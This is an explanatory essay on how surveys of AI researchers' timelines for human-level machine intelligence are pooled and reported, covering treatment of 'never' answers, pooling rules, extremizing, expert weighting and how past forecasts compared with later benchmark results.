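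A respondent might put the 10% date 20 years away and the 50% date 60 years away, then type "never" for 90%, which Grace and colleagues count as 100 million years. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 135 years. By year 100 million it is at 100%, which is ten percentage points too high, and the error would be the same if they had recorded "never" as 10 million years. This probably explains why they found that their results did not depend on the number they picked. It also means that the fitted curve doesn't reflect this person's doubt that machine intelligence will ever arrive at all.

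The averages in the Müller and Bostrom poll leave out answers of "never". Only 2 people ticked "never" for the 10% date and 7 for the 50% date, so leaving them out has little effect on those dates. But 28 ticked it for the 90% date, and if the reported median of 2075 excludes them, it is too early as a summary of the whole group. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of the years people named. This works for a median because it depends only on the order of the answers, whereas a mean would require a number for "never".

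A better method is to treat "never" as probability that no date receives. Let E be the chance that the event ever happens, and F(t) the chance that it happens by year t *if* it ever does. Then

P(by t) = E × F(t)

F climbs to 100%, and P levels off at E. P reaches a probability p in the year that F reaches p/E. If p is larger than E, P never reaches p. A person with E at 70% has a median date but no 90% date, and a person with E at 30% has neither. The FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10% are compatible with an E of 30%, so the list of possible medians in the table should include "none".

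Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability of "never" separately. The median AI researcher gave 10% and the mean was 29%, which suggests that a minority have very strong doubts. Anyone who gave more than 10% to "never" could not truthfully name a date by which the probability would reach 90%, but the form did not accept "never" as an answer to that question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier and less reliable.

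### Conditional dates

LEAP's question about AGI has the same structure, with a deadline in place of "ever". The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for when. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, and linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives a 50% chance by about 2057.

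A gamma curve fitted to the three quartiles gives the same date, about 2057. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, which is 50% divided by 80%. The choice of curve matters little here because that point lies between two of the person's answers rather than beyond the last one.

The dates are conditional on agreement before 2100, so the conditional curve should reach 100% by then, but the gamma puts about 4% of its probability after 2100. A curve with an upper limit at 2100 would fix this. The 20% of probability outside the conditional curve covers both "after 2100" and "never", and the published figures don't show how the panelists would divide it.

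The larger uncertainty comes from multiplying two medians that may belong to different people. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 30% that the event happens before 2100. In the same order, they give chances of 70%, 10% and 50% that it happens by 2050 if it happens before 2100 at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own products are 66.5%, 8% and 15%, so the median panelist gives the event only a 15% chance by 2050. If the second set of answers had come in the order 50%, 70% and 10%, both medians would be the same, but the median panelist would give the event a 47.5% chance by 2050.

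The discrepancy is probably smaller with a large panel than in this invented case, but its size and direction depend on whether the people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also expect it late if it does. The Institute could resolve this by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

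## Combining many people's curves into one

Once each respondent has a curve, an analyst can pool the curves into one forecast. The pooling rule can shift the 2023 result by decades, whereas the choice of curve family hardly changed it.

### The main rules

Suppose three people give HLMI chances of 2%, 10% and 70% by the same year. The simplest rule is the mean of their probabilities:

pooled p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n = (2% + 10% + 70%)/3 = 27%

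Grace and colleagues use this rule, repeating the sum for every year to get a full curve. The median is the middle answer, 10%.

The geometric mean of odds uses the odds, p/(1 − p), in place of the probabilities. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled p = pooled odds/(1 + pooled odds)

The three people's odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 7/3. Their product is 1/189, whose cube root is about 0.174, so the pooled probability is 0.174/1.174, or 15%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

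An analyst can also pick a probability and average the years in which people's curves reach it:

pooled t(p) = (t₁(p) + t₂(p) + … + tₙ(p))/n

This needs whole curves, so suppose that the year in question is ten years away and that each person assumes a constant hazard rate. Their curves reach 50% after 343, 66 and 6 years, with a mean of 138 years. The table shows the result of applying each rule to these three curves.

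| Rule | Chance within 10 years | Reaches 10% after | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 27% | 3 years | 50 years | 599 years |
| Median | 10% | 10 years | 66 years | 219 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 7 years | 31 years | 70 years |
| Mean of years | 5% | 21 years | 138 years | 459 years |

The geometric mean of the odds gives a lower chance of HLMI than the plain mean for the first ten years, but it reaches 50% almost twenty years sooner. The most optimistic person is about 98% sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, and odds that high raise the geometric mean a lot.

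The table has no row for the median of years because it gives the same curve as the median of probabilities. The median probability for 2060 is at least 50% if most people's curves have reached 50% by then. Those people's 50% dates fall in 2060 or earlier, so the median date does too. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not written down a proof. The argument works for any odd number of people. With an even number, the two medians can differ slightly because each is an average of two middle values.

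### How much weight an extreme answer gets

Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, (1%, 10%) and (0.1%, 10%). The first forecast is ten times lower in the second pair, but the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the person said 0.1%. Their answer should move the pooled forecast a long way if they have strong evidence, but not if they are just overconfident. The mean limits the damage from overconfidence, since one person among a thousand can't shift it by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

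The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean because probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose HLMI must arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2070, or later. One expert gives these periods 50%, 25% and 25%, a second gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. The mean gives each period a third.

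One reader replied that the analyst could scale the three numbers up until they total 100%. The post's author objected that the chance of HLMI before 2040 would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the later periods. The problem is milder if the analyst pools only the cumulative probabilities and subtracts to get the chance for each period, but the result then differs from applying the same pooling rule to that period directly.

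The mean is also the right rule if one expert has all the useful information and nobody can tell which expert it is, but it is wrong if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each separately finds evidence that lowers their forecast to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the evidence divides them by nine, and the combined forecast should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined forecast should be 50%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 25% in both cases.

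Readers of the post also offered a counterexample to averaging probabilities. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader simulated experts who all watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight, beat averaging probabilities.

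Methods based on log odds also have a better track record on short-term questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested one such rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and found that it outperformed several widely used rules. Commenters on the post report that the average of log odds and the median have both beaten the mean on Metaculus questions.

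This probably doesn't carry over to AI researchers asked about 2060. An extreme answer to a geopolitical question often comes from someone who has followed the latest news, but a survey respondent who gives full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within ten years may just be rounding.

### Answers in the millions, and answers of 0% and 100%

Averaging years fails when a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents who named years for HLMI, the mean was 41 years for the 10% point and 1,310 years for the 50% point, while the medians were 5 and 20 years.

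The means for FAOL range from 508,000 years for the 10% point to about a million for the 90% point. Roughly 390 people answered in this format, so two to four answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would be enough to produce those means. If Grace and colleagues had counted "never" as 10 million years instead, the means would have been about a tenth as large. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because a person who says "never" counts as 0% in every year.

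The geometric mean of years, which multiplies the years and takes the nth root, reduces the influence of huge answers, but one answer of zero years makes the result zero. Adamczewski found that this method had much the same problems as the geometric mean of odds. The median was the only way of pooling years that he could apply.

The geometric mean of odds fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. If the first person in the example says 0% instead of 2%, the mean falls only from 27% to 26.7% and the median stays at 10%, but the geometric mean falls from 15% to 0%. Similarly, one answer of 100% makes the pooled forecast 100%, as long as nobody says 0%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

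Answers of 0% or 100% are common in ESPAI. Besides the many answers of 0% for FAOL within ten years, more than a quarter of fixed-years respondents gave the automation of retail salespeople a 100% chance within fifty. Even when people avoid 0% and 100%, their fitted curves can come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to exactly 0% or 100%. Computers can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but they round a probability that falls short of 100% by the same amount to exactly 100%. Very confident optimists therefore count as certain sooner than equally confident sceptics.

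### Capping the extremes

One remedy is to cap the answers before pooling them, which statisticians call winsorizing. With a cap of 1%, answers below 1% become 1% and answers above 99% become 99%.

The result then depends on the cap. For answers of 0%, 10% and 70%, the geometric mean of odds is 23% with a cap of 10%, 12% with a cap of 1%, 6% with a cap of 0.1% and 3% with a cap of 0.01%. Nothing in the answers favours one cap over another, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline results.

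He did use it to see how strongly the plain mean discounts extreme views. In his informal comparison, the mean of the ESPAI curves roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with a cap of 10%. He considers that an extreme level of distrust, given that the survey asks half its respondents when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious, and extremizing tries to correct this by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

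t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, the mean of 27% from the example becomes 8%.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for the correction. First, errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 99%, an answer can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so the mean of many noisy answers falls below 99%. The median does not have this problem. Second, people who know that they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, but if each lacks a different part, the group knows more than any member and can be more confident. This second reason applies to both the mean and the median.

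Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 two-option questions about world events from a forecasting tournament. With the best value of a, the Brier score of the mean forecast, a measure of squared error, improved from 0.187 to 0.148 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert. It improved from 0.196 to 0.139 among the others, a better score than the experts'. The best value of a was 2.43 for the experts' mean and 3.08 for the others'. The medians needed less correction, with best values of 1.78 and 2.34. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they chose each value using the same questions they scored it on. They also mention later cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasts had been much too extreme.

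Questions in that tournament were open for 56 days on average. Applying a = 2.5 to the 2023 HLMI forecast would lower the chance of HLMI by 2031 from 20% to 3% and raise the chance by 2110 from 80% to 97%. The 50% date would stay at 2047, because the formula does not change a probability of 50%. We would need decades to find out whether either change improved the forecast.

Extremizing may not suit AI timelines. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that the case for extremizing weakens when experts share information, and that sometimes the pooled forecast should even be moved the other way. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same models, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand people with independent information would.

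Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate, the probability people would give before seeing any specific evidence, rather than far from 50%. Where it rains on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. There is no agreed base rate for machine intelligence. Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, based on little more than how long researchers have been trying to build it. The 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI is higher, at 20% by 2031. Extremizing away from Davidson's figure would therefore raise the early probabilities, whereas the formula above would lower them.

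### Giving accurate people more weight

All the rules so far treat respondents equally. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to people who do well on a test. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) describes the test, in which experts answer about ten questions from their own field alongside the main questions. For each test question, they give percentiles for a quantity whose true value the organisers know or will soon learn.

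In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane explain that each expert gets two scores. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy. If an expert is 90% sure of each range they give, about nine in ten true values should fall inside. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by naming a range wide enough to include everything. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then takes a weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

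The weights can change the pooled forecast a great deal. If the people who said 2%, 10% and 70% get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the forecast is 11%. With the weights reversed, it is 45%.

Testing experts seems worthwhile, because knowing a subject doesn't guarantee good probabilities. *Expert Elicitation* reports that the method was applied 33 separate times from 2006 to March 2015, and that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies, although the comparison used the same test questions that had set the weights. Weighting has also helped in geopolitical forecasting. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which weights from a statistical model made the pooled forecast more accurate than weights based on forecasters'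 confidence.

For HLMI, the obvious test questions are about AI progress over the next year or two, but people who predict next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the report on the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, found no statistically significant correlation between people's forecasts for near-term milestones and for human-level machine intelligence. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, a test on one seems unlikely to identify the right answers to the other. Each ESPAI respondent also forecasts only four AI tasks, which is too few to score anyone reliably.

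*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) distinguishes two ways to choose a pooling rule. The empirical way is to try several rules on past events and keep the most accurate. The theoretical way is to start with a model of what the forecasters know. There are almost no past results for forecasts of events decades away, so the choice rests mainly on theory.

### What pooling does to the 2023 results

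The mean and median differ even before any curves are fitted. Among fixed-years respondents, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18% and the median was 10%. For FAOL, the mean was 6% and the median 0% within ten years, and 25% and 10% within fifty years.

Adamczewski's results for the full curves are below. The first two rows use gamma curves and the mean, as the original analysis did. The last row uses curves that match every answer exactly, takes the median, and combines both questions.

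| Pooling rule | Question | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median | HLMI and FAOL together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, while Adamczewski gives 2110. The difference may arise because he wrote new code for his analysis.

The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. It can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents give the event almost no chance, however sure everyone else is. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the curves do. By 2500, most curves put FAOL at nearly 100%, but a minority of sceptics still keeps the mean far below the median.

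The reverse happens in the early years. If a fifth of respondents are certain that FAOL will have arrived by some year, the mean is at least 20% even if everyone else says 0%. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The median therefore puts more of the probability in the middle years.

Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of AI with subjective experience. Among AI researchers, the mean estimate of the chance of such AI by 2030 was 23% and the median was 10%. For 2050 both were about 50%, and for 2060 the median was slightly higher, at 59% against a mean of 57%.

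The 2019 survey used a different kind of median. Its analysts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves by taking the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They had planned to use the mean of probabilities, but switched because they had seen evidence that the new method was more accurate and because outliers affect it less. The resulting curve was steeper, with nearly the same 50% date. They suspect it was too steep, partly because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%.

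Another drawback is that the median shape and the median scale may come from different people. For example, three curves with shapes of 1, 3 and 9 and scales of 60, 5 and 10 years reach 50% after about 42, 13 and 87 years, so the median date is 42 years away. But the median shape is 3 and the median scale is 10 years, and a curve with those values reaches 50% after only 27 years.

The ordinary median has its own weakness when opinion is split. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If 51 people say 95% and 50 say 5%, the median is 95%. If one of the 51 switches to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the mean falls by less than one percentage point. In such a group, a median or mean near 50% would match almost nobody's view.

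Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose the median because it gives the same result whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". For someone who has to act on the forecast, the mean seems the better default for predictions about the next decade or two, because it counts the minority who expect HLMI soon. Its late dates deserve less trust, since a date like 2843 depends almost entirely on how the analyst extended the sceptics' curves beyond their last answers.

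### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski combines HLMI and FAOL by pooling the answers to both questions. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers, using some more than once, to give the two questions equal weight.

The merged forecast differs from the original ones in both the question and the pooling rule. Calculating the mean of the merged pool separates the two effects. With equal weights, this mean is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL means. By 2110 those are 80% and 50%, so the merged mean would be 65%, but the merged median passes 80% in 2103. By 2048 the merged mean would be about a third, compared with 20% for the merged median. Merging alone therefore puts the forecast between the two original curves, and switching to the median then lowers the early part and raises the late part.

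The best argument for merging is that if HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, the gap between their dates is mostly error. Averaging two flawed measurements of the same thing is usually better than picking one.

On the other hand, if the gap comes from real differences between the questions, the merged date of 2073 matches neither question that respondents were asked. The equal weights are also a choice, since counting every respondent once would give HLMI about 69% of the weight. And averaging hides the conflict between the two sets of answers. The mean forecasts put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%, and the chance of FAOL by then at less than 20%.

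Merging makes sense for someone who needs one number, as long as the separate results appear next to it.

### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

Charts of the ESPAI forecasts show a shaded band around the mean curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The analysts calculate it with a bootstrap. They pick respondents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size, then recalculate the mean. They repeat this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting means. It indicates how much the mean might have changed if the organisers had surveyed different people from the same population.

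With a large sample, this band is narrow however much people disagree. Suppose 1,500 people answer, and a third of them say 2%, a third 10% and a third 70%. The mean is 27%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 29%, but nobody's answer is within 17 points of the mean. Surveying four times as many people would halve the width of the band without changing how much they disagree.

Grace and colleagues warn about this in their caption, explaining that the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged. Adamczewski accepts that they interpret the band correctly but worries that casual readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

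He replaces it with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of individual curves. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, his median forecast is 20% and the range is 1% to 60%. By 2103 the range is 25% to 100%. He also tried wider ranges, but the one containing 95% of the curves covered almost the entire chart.

Some of this spread comes from merging two questions and two formats, which produce different answers even from similar people. But respondents also disagree widely when asked the same question in the same format. When fixed-years respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. For FAOL within 50 years, they ran from 0% to 60%.

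### What a careful report should show

A report needs to give at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates. Adamczewski recommends this even for a one-sentence summary. For a simpler version, he suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is better than a single year, but it leaves out the 20% chance of an earlier date, which may be what a government planning for the 2030s most needs to know.

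The report should show the spread of individual answers next to the pooled curve, labelled so that nobody mistakes it for a confidence interval. It should also name the pooling rule and show how far the dates move under another one. If the analysts capped any answers or replaced "never" with a number, the report should give the value they used and the number of people affected.

Each date should appear with the question wording that produced it, alongside the results for the other wording and for each answer format. A short summary of the 2023 survey might give the average respondent's probability of HLMI as 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It might add that people asked instead about occupations gave a 50% date around 2110, and that the middle 70% of answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

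Finally, the analysts should publish the anonymous answers and the code. The earlier ESPAI analyses relied on files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski's version is public and includes the data, so a reader who prefers a different pooling rule can apply it and see what changes. AI Impacts plans to use this version for future surveys.

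## How the forecasts have compared with events

The best-known failed forecasts of machine intelligence were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected such predictions for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) and found that many put machine intelligence 15 to 25 years away.

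Michie's respondents in 1972 were more cautious, but their median answer of 2022 was still too early. Events have hardly tested the later surveys. In all four of Müller and Bostrom's groups, the median respondent gave their weaker kind of HLMI a 10% chance by some year between 2020 and 2024, and ESPAI's 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither kind arrived by those dates, but most things with a 10% chance don't happen, so this is very weak evidence against the forecasts. The 50% dates from these surveys are all 2040 or later. For now, we can check the respondents' judgment only by looking at their predictions for smaller milestones.

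### ESPAI's narrower tasks

The 2016 ESPAI also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as translating text, writing a school essay and folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked which of them AI had publicly achieved by early 2023. The experts' forecasts implied that AI would have achieved nine by then, and Levermore counted ten.

The forecasts got a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gets 0.25. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if the experts had multiplied their predicted wait for each task by 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had divided it by 1.5. Over the first six or seven years, then, these forecasts did not tend to be too late.

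The experts seem to have had a good sense of the overall pace of progress but little idea of which tasks AI would master first. Someone who spread the nine expected successes evenly over the 32 tasks, giving each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the experts. They gave even odds, for example, that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and it was doing so in 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall, but points out that AI had still not mastered laundry folding or the game Angry Birds, both of which the typical respondent had expected by then.

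Scoring these tasks takes some judgment. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab has tried. Levermore counted only public achievements, so the total is probably too low. Later respondents, however, seem to have found the 2016 dates too early. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

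For 33 of 39 tasks, respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do the task within ten years. The six exceptions were wiring a house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine learning paper, writing a new one, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Most of the survey's task forecasts were therefore not especially late, and any late weighting would mostly be found in those six.

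### The open problem in mathematics

By December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and solve one "without more input from humans". AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, so the 2024 wording was probably the same. Any problem on such a list would count, not just the seven with a million-dollar prize.

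AI probably met this description in 2026. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of August OpenAI had published a construction that settled a question about infinite groups, open since 1999. That question may be too recent for such a list, but Todd reports that in September AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model got most of its problems as a single prompt, which fits the condition about human input well.

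The respondents' median forecast was a wait of about 29 years, and the actual wait was 21 months if the September result holds up. Their median still allowed for a solution by 2026. It implies about a 4% chance of one in the first 21 months if the hazard rate is constant, and a smaller chance if the rate starts low and rises.

The respondents underestimated how good AI would be at mathematics in general. A single surprise that was given a 4% chance would be weak evidence of this. If each of the six hardest tasks had an independent 4% chance of arriving that soon, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would, and everyone would talk about that one afterwards. But AI also solved hundreds of other problems, which a lucky breakthrough on one problem would not explain.

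Other forecasters were more accurate, though few did well. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This was an easier target than ESPAI's, because substantial help was enough. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

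### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's comparison

LEAP's panelists have also forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that usually take specialists hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains difficult programming problems. The table compares some of the panelists' forecasts with results from Todd and from the Forecasting Research Institute.

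| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| The same, end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | As above |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in spring 2026 |
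| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Institute reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on problems from the third quarter of 2025, while Todd gives 53%. A reader of the Institute's post explains that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight out of 15, so the sources may differ by only three problems. On either figure, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early. But each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to two correct answers.

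Todd dates METR's three-hour result to April, while the Forecasting Research Institute dates it to 8 May, three days before its survey closed. A few panelists may therefore have known the result when they answered. In any case, AI had already achieved most of the growth that the median expert expected in 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

LEAP's forecasts were too low, as earlier ones had been. In a September 2025 paper, the Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

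In October 2026, Todd used results like these to compare groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

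Todd built the comparison largely around forecasts he had made himself, in a March 2025 article and as a LEAP panelist from that August, rather than choosing questions at random. Many of the forecasts concern benchmark scores and company revenue, which rose unusually fast. If AI in general improves faster than expected, scores in mathematics and coding will both beat their forecasts, so two such misses are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

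Timing also biases the comparison, because Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026, and some for 2030, before those dates. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until its date arrives. Early scoring will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even among unbiased forecasters. This makes Todd's ranking of the groups less certain, but it can't explain misses as large as FrontierMath's, or the forecast for work tasks, which was too low on its due date.

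Todd also judges company leaders less harshly than AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Part of the disagreement may arise because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Five predictions are also a very small sample.

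### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

A survey by AI Digest avoids the timing problem, because its questions all had the same deadline of 31 December 2025. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, which include these:

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
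| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

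The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high and the one for OSWorld somewhat too low. Among the benchmarks, only the Cybench forecast was far off. Forecasters who explained their low Cybench numbers often argued that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might make their models look dangerous. The largest error was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in 2025 once the outdated starting figure is corrected. The forecasters also expected far more public concern than there was.

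The 421 participants were not typical AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). During that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this already beat the median that earlier participants had forecast for the end of 2025. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement, so much of the accuracy on FrontierMath came from seeing o3's score first.

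Still, those participants used that information well. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Eight months later, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most LEAP panelists gave lower figures. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman within three years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of them estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate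 to about 75% in July. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about a year and a half.

The slowest of these measures was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred. A plain mean over individual predictions gives 75%.

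This record gives little support to anyone who expects a long wait. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, and growth in computing and staff slowed as they expected, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is a delay of one to three years, but still well before ESPAI's date of 2047. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

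Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. HLMI is defined by what machines could do, so normal GDP figures can't rule out that it is close. But they are good evidence that it has not already arrived, because employers would have strong reasons to use a machine that did every job better and more cheaply than people.

### What a milestone shows about HLMI

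HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so it arrives only with the last one. If the tasks become feasible in years T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, then

HLMI year = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Achieving one task 28 years earlier than forecast changes the date when the last task is achieved only if that task would have been last. But a forecaster should also expect the remaining tasks sooner if whatever made mathematics easier helps with them too.

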